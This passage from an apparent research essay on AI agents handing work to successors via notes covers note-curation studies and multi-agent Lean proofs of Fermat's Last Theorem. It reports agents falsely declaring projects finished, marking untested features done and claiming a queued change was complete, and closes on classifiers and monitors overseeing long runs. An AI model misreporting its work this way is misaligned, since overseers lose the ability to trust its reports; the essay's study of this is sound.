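examples. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 50% and the target is 90%, the agent needs 3,960 examples. With 1,000 ideas it needs nearly 400,000. For a suitable model that learns in its weights, the number depends on how complicated the rule for combining ideas is. If that complexity grows in proportion to the number of ideas, then ten times as many ideas require about ten times as many examples, instead of a hundred times.

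The proof assumes that a, the share of unseen pairs the agent can handle, stays below the target. An agent that can already handle 90% of unseen pairs needs no stored pairs to reach a target of 90%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect a to be low when a model has seen little of the relevant rule in training, as with a new medical procedure or a company's own legal conventions. The proof also assumes that the model with changing weights has a suitable way of learning the rule.

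A good note can help a worker solve new problems by stating the rule. In calculus, 100 functions can form 4,950 products of two different functions. A worker who had only a set of solved examples, and didn't know what they had in common, might need to see most of the products worked out. The product rule covers all 4,950 in one line, and a worker who has it can differentiate products that nobody has tried. Xu and colleagues agree that a written rule or program can generalise perfectly while the model has it in view.

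Zhang and colleagues found that raw records are safer than general lessons, but a team that relies on records alone may need an enormous number of them. To need fewer, the team has to find the rules, and models often make mistakes when they try to turn experience into rules.

The experiments don't show how often the stronger claim holds. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which storing an agent's reflections in its weights worked better than storing them as text, especially on unfamiliar types of question. In another study they cite, examples in the context window prepared models for new material about as well as training on them did. Training the weights also had no advantage in the tests with physics textbooks. Xu and colleagues describe a matched comparison on leading models but did not run it. An agent would meet the ideas of a subject one at a time over many sessions, then face problems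 that combine them. Researchers would compare stored records, written rules, training and a mixture of these, all at the same cost. If the system with fixed weights consistently did as well as the one that could change them, the claim about performance would be wrong for that subject.

Unaided competence may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that outside aids work by changing the task. A shopping list lets shoppers recognise items instead of recalling them, but it doesn't improve their memory. Short-lived thinkers would always have their notes, so what they could do without them may matter only for knowledge that has to come to mind unprompted.

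### Which failures better notes could prevent

Some notes are wrong. In an early version of Hippo, one task asked which of a user's GitLab projects had more than 100 stars. The answer was none, and the model that wrote the notes could see this. It wrote a note advising the answer "N/A" if no project had enough stars. The model attempting three related tasks retrieved this note and answered "N/A" each time, although suitable projects existed, so all 24 attempts failed. In a later version, the writer no longer received the answer directly, and lucky successes no longer served as examples. The new note described how to sort the projects by stars and check the numbers, and all 24 attempts succeeded.

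Better curation can prevent mistakes like this if someone can tell sound reasoning from luck. Hippo's judge did this well, agreeing with human reviewers in 183 of 194 cases. But it was judging ordinary tasks on websites, where a skipped search is easy to spot. A skipped step would be much harder to notice in a kind of argument that nobody has mastered.

Other notes state a sound lesson too broadly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, advice on moving an object from one place to another misled the model when it had to clean the object first. Deleting one note about online shopping raised the model's success rate, because the note had led the model to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now".

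Careful writing may reduce this kind of failure more easily than any other. One of Hippo's tasks was to find the customer with the most completed orders. In some of its reflections, the model recommended a report that counts all orders, while in another it insisted on a list that could be limited to completed ones. The final note explained when to use each. On the next such task, the model succeeded in all eight attempts with notes, compared with two without them. EMMA, a system from Niu and colleagues, adds nothing permanent to its notes if it decides that a failure was a one-off slip.

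However, a writer can only state the conditions they know about. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model one type of puzzle, its notes continued to work for exact repeats but failed for simple variations. The model had mistaken details of those puzzles for part of the method. Raw records are useful because a later thinker who has seen more cases can use them to correct the lesson.

Song and colleagues examined 363 occasions when Hippo had a suitable note available, and it chose one on 273 of them (75%). Hippo first searches for the five most similar notes, then has the model pick one or none. In 63 of the 90 misses, the search did not find a suitable note, and in the other 27 the model passed it over. Showing the model the whole collection instead lowered the success rate to 48%. When no suitable note existed, Hippo still chose a note 38% of the time.

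Better search should help with these cases. But Song and colleagues counted a note as suitable only if it came from a task with the same pattern of wording, such as the same question about a different product. It is harder, especially for beginners, to find a note about a problem that looks different but involves the same principle.

Finally, a thinker may find the right note and fail to use it. Hippo had a note to wait for confirmation when an online shop reports that a change is queued. In one later attempt, the model selected all 16 correct products and submitted the change, but reported that it had finished while the change was still queued. Clearer wording might have prevented this, but the note was already fairly clear.

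Training the model that reads the records seems to help more. In Ferraz and colleagues' tests, a small model given two relevant records completed 48% of the hard household chores. They then trained it on easy chores only. When it trained without records and received them afterwards, it completed 67% of the hard chores. When it trained with records in view, so that it could learn to use them, it completed 89%. The same training raised success on hard science tasks from 19% to 42%, but did not help a smaller model on those tasks.

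This training changes the weights, but it happens before the model starts on the new type of task. Supporters of factored cognition could therefore use it without giving up short-lived thinkers, just as Ought could train a person to write good notes before copying him. The model learned how to use examples, and it could apply that skill to chores it had not trained on.

None of these remedies has been tested on notes full of new concepts. A model can misread a note about stock levels or project members, but it already knows what those things are. A thinker in a new field may find the right note and not understand it because it depends on three ideas he has never met. Better search can't fix that, so somebody would have to rewrite the note to rely on fewer new ideas at once while keeping what made it useful.

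## What long projects run by successive AI agents show

Companies now give AI agents (models that can run commands and edit files) jobs that last for days and produce far more text than one context window can hold. An agent on such a job may have to start with only what earlier agents wrote. These projects are not controlled experiments, but they test handovers on a much larger scale than Ought's relays did, and some have succeeded at very hard tasks.

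### How an agent takes over a project

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Some agents tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken, undocumented code. Later agents sometimes saw how much was already built and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as done without checking that they worked from start to finish.

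Anthropic's remedy was mostly a set of files. The first agent writes a progress log, a list of the features the product needs and a script that sets up the software. It saves these in a version-control system, which keeps every earlier version of the code with a short note on each change. Each later agent reads the log and the recent changes, builds one unfinished feature, tests it and updates the log. If it breaks something, the next agent can restore a version that worked. Ought's relay players had already developed much the same habits.

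In Anthropic's newer system, one agent plans, another writes the code and a third evaluates it, so the agent that built a feature no longer decides whether it works. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled. Anthropic dealt with this by resetting the context. A fresh thinker with notes can evidently do better than one whose context window is nearly full, though Anthropic warns that such fixes go out of date as models improve.

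A very simple setup can produce a large piece of work. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wrote a few lines of code that start a new session of Claude, Anthropic's model, whenever the last one ends. The instructions told Claude to break the problem into small pieces, track its work and decide what to do next. According to Harness Guide's *Agent Teams*, sixteen copies working in parallel for about two weeks produced a C compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

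### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of a harder project, the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days turning a simplified version of it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They wrote 13 million lines, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

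Several earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng, who is also a researcher at Anthropic, directed the work.

Prove2Me keeps a network of theorem statements, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* calls cards. An agent that finds a card too hard can post smaller statements, prove the card from them, and leave them for other agents to prove. In the earlier exercise about seven-dimensional space, one card would say that T² + T + I is never nilpotent. An agent could prove it in a few lines by assuming that every operator on a real space of odd dimension has an eigenvector, and that assumption would become a second card. Lean checks the first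 proof against the statement on the second card, even if no one has proved that statement yet. The top card becomes a theorem once agents have proved every card below it.

This is Ought's recursion with a shared memory added. Each card has a description in ordinary language, so an agent on one branch can search for results from any other. In Christiano's plain tree, a worker who needed a result from another branch would have had to request all of that branch's work again.

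The only mathematics people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the final theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published account of the proof, built on Lean's main library of mathematics, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects by human mathematicians. Experts had already found the proof, named the ideas in it and put them in order.

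### Whether later agents gained from earlier ones

The team's pace rose from about 1,000 theorems a day over the first two days to roughly 2,000 a day over the next four and about 4,000 a day over the last five. This could be because each result made the next one easier to prove. It could also be because the agents split the later work into smaller pieces, since a trivial lemma and a major result each count as one theorem.

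Two individual cases are more convincing. On the tenth day, an agent took over a step that the team had expected to last weeks and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. It explained that a proof it had written two days earlier "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". The same evening, a reviewing agent pointed out that another supposedly large job could be done in a few lines, using two lemmas already on the platform and something the team had built that afternoon. Beginners with a searchable library find it difficult to recognise an old result in a new form. These agents managed it, though in the first case the agent had written the earlier proof itself.

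(The time saved is uncertain, because the agents' estimates were poor. On the fifth morning their plan gave the rest of Mazur's argument one to three weeks, and they finished it that night.)

Much of the earlier work was never properly shared. Claude assessed the finished proof at Anthropic's request and reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The failed attempts were still of some use, since about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from them.

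Anthropic then ran the project again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. Each agent had its own workspace and could submit finished proofs to a common store. The agents also shared an empty database.

The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) recounts what they did with it. Within ten minutes the lead had set up five tables in the database, for assigning jobs, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. Anthropic had given the team 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself. After 27 minutes the helpers had proved three and judged 47 too hard for the time available. The lead put those 47 aside and moved nearly all the helpers to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. The last big obstacle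 was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of being finished. About 750 helpers broke it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. The whole proof was complete 18 minutes later.

Ought's much smaller trees often went unfinished. This tree shows that very deep splitting can work, at least in mathematics that people have already worked out, and that agents can set up their own system of notes.

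The second run used a third as many output tokens as the first and produced a proof one seventh as long. Anthropic gave the new team 47 lemmas from the earlier agents' work, but also 59 milestones, the necessary definitions and a newer model, so the earlier work may not explain the improvement. Choosing definitions and milestones is a large part of writing a textbook, and nobody has reported how the team would have done without them.

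### Relying on a result without understanding it

An agent that uses a proved card needs to understand only the card's statement. It can ignore the 7,300 lines of proof behind the statement and doesn't have to trust whoever wrote them. In Ought's longest relay, by contrast, one wrong line remained until the last player because finding it required understanding a long program written by strangers.

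Mathematicians feel the same need. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that nobody can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. A proof in Lean removes the need to rely on them. In November 2026 five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof of the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind much of particle physics. They checked that the Lean version stated the right problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language.

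The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups of symmetries, shows what happens without a checker. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades. It was about 15,000 pages long by 1985, when Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* introduced it to general readers, and hardly anyone has read all of it. This matches Christiano's picture of a theory that different people hold in parts. By the early 1980s experts had announced that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not close until 2004.

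An agent can't use Lean to find out whether a statement is worth proving, or whether it is true before someone has proved it. In the first Fermat run, other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review because the reviewer had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. A false statement like this wastes time, but it can't corrupt the final result because nobody will be able to prove it.

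A badly chosen definition is more dangerous, since agents can prove true theorems about the wrong thing. The Fermat team was safe from this because the final theorem involves only whole numbers and powers, and a separate program confirmed that its statement matched the standard one. The agents could not have proved the theorem if their intermediate definitions had been useless. People developing a new theory have no such fixed target, and a checker would accept correct theorems about a useless concept.

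Axiom Math faced this difficulty when its AI agents translated the Stacks Project into Lean. The project is an online reference work of about 7,654 pages, much of it on algebraic geometry, and the definitions had to fit together across 16 million lines. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that a Lean expert taught the agents taste at first and that, according to the chief executive, they later picked it up themselves. That would be the most interesting kind of learning, because no checker can grade taste. But Axiom also trains its own models, so the taste may be in the models' weights rather than in any notes.

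Software tests provide weaker assurance. They show only that a program works on the cases somebody thought of, so an agent can pass the tests for one feature while breaking another feature that has no tests.

### Research that no program can check

In most research, an agent's notes contain claims that nobody can confirm by running a program. For example, an agent may write that a new method works better than an old one when the only reason is that the agent tuned the new one more carefully. A successor can rerun the code and get the same numbers without learning whether the comparison was fair.

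An agent could therefore do all the engineering well and still reach a conclusion that an expert would reject. Running the program wouldn't be enough to catch the problem, because judging a conclusion takes someone who understands the subject. A chain of short-lived thinkers that inherited such a conclusion might build on it for many episodes. The controlled studies of notes found a similar danger on a small scale, where faulty lessons led to more faulty lessons.

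A team in a new field could look for parts of it that a program can check. Physicists can test predictions against data, and engineers can see whether a device works. But these checks come only after someone has spent a long time deciding what to predict or build, and they seldom show which note was wrong.

### What the agents already knew

The agents' published reasoning on Fermat's Last Theorem is full of half-remembered mathematics. While checking one step, an agent tried to recall why the prime 5 needs special care. It cited a proposition in Wiles's paper and a lemma in Darmon, Diamond and Taylor by number, then reconstructed the argument. Another agent misremembered a number as 1, saw that a formula didn't fit and corrected the number to 2. The agents were working as a trained specialist does, not as Yudkowsky's bright person with a day to live and only arithmetic would have to.

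So the project shows that agents can pass on an enormous piece of work to one another in a field they know, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could have learned the field from one another. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports a similar view from Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician whose group had a five-year grant for the same job. He thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalisation can now do.

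The proof itself is not a textbook either. Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the published files because the comments mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and Claude itself judged that the files are not readable as mathematics. A later agent could cite any of the 29,500 theorems, but nobody has tested whether reading the files would make it better at number theory.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is stronger evidence in one respect because the agents had no known proof to follow. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours and took another 17 to formalize it in Lean. A very large team therefore extended a field, but the agents' weights again already contained most of what mathematicians had written about it.

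None of these projects had a comparison group. Nobody gave the same number of tokens to agents who couldn't read one another's notes, or to a single agent working alone for longer. The developers also chose which projects to describe, so we hear more about the long projects that finished than about those that failed. Anthropic's failed early attempts on Fermat, for example, are known mainly because a later one succeeded. This selection casts no doubt on the proofs, which Lean has checked.

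### Episodes are no longer fifteen minutes long

Today's agents are not very short-lived by Ought's standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates each model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best models scored about an hour, or four of Ought's episodes, and models have improved a great deal since.

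In the simple model, where each concept takes 20 minutes to learn, a one-hour episode was too short for a step that needs three new concepts. In an episode that covered a full eight-hour workday, a worker could learn 12 concepts and still have half the day left. If present-day episodes were that long, many fields would no longer need to be split so finely, and much of the worry about catching up would disappear.

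But METR's figure comes from tasks, mostly in software, whose subject both the skilled person and the model had already learned. It doesn't measure how much unfamiliar material a model can master in one episode. Byrnes put that at about what a person learns in a minute, and a model could improve greatly on METR's tasks without proving him wrong.

Longer episodes are also harder to oversee, and ease of oversight was one of the original reasons for keeping episodes short. An overseer can read everything a person writes in a fifteen-minute session. In the second Fermat run, each agent wrote about two million tokens on average, as much text as three or four physics textbooks. No person could have read it all, so Anthropic used a classifier to check every command before it ran and a monitor to review the agents' actions afterwards.
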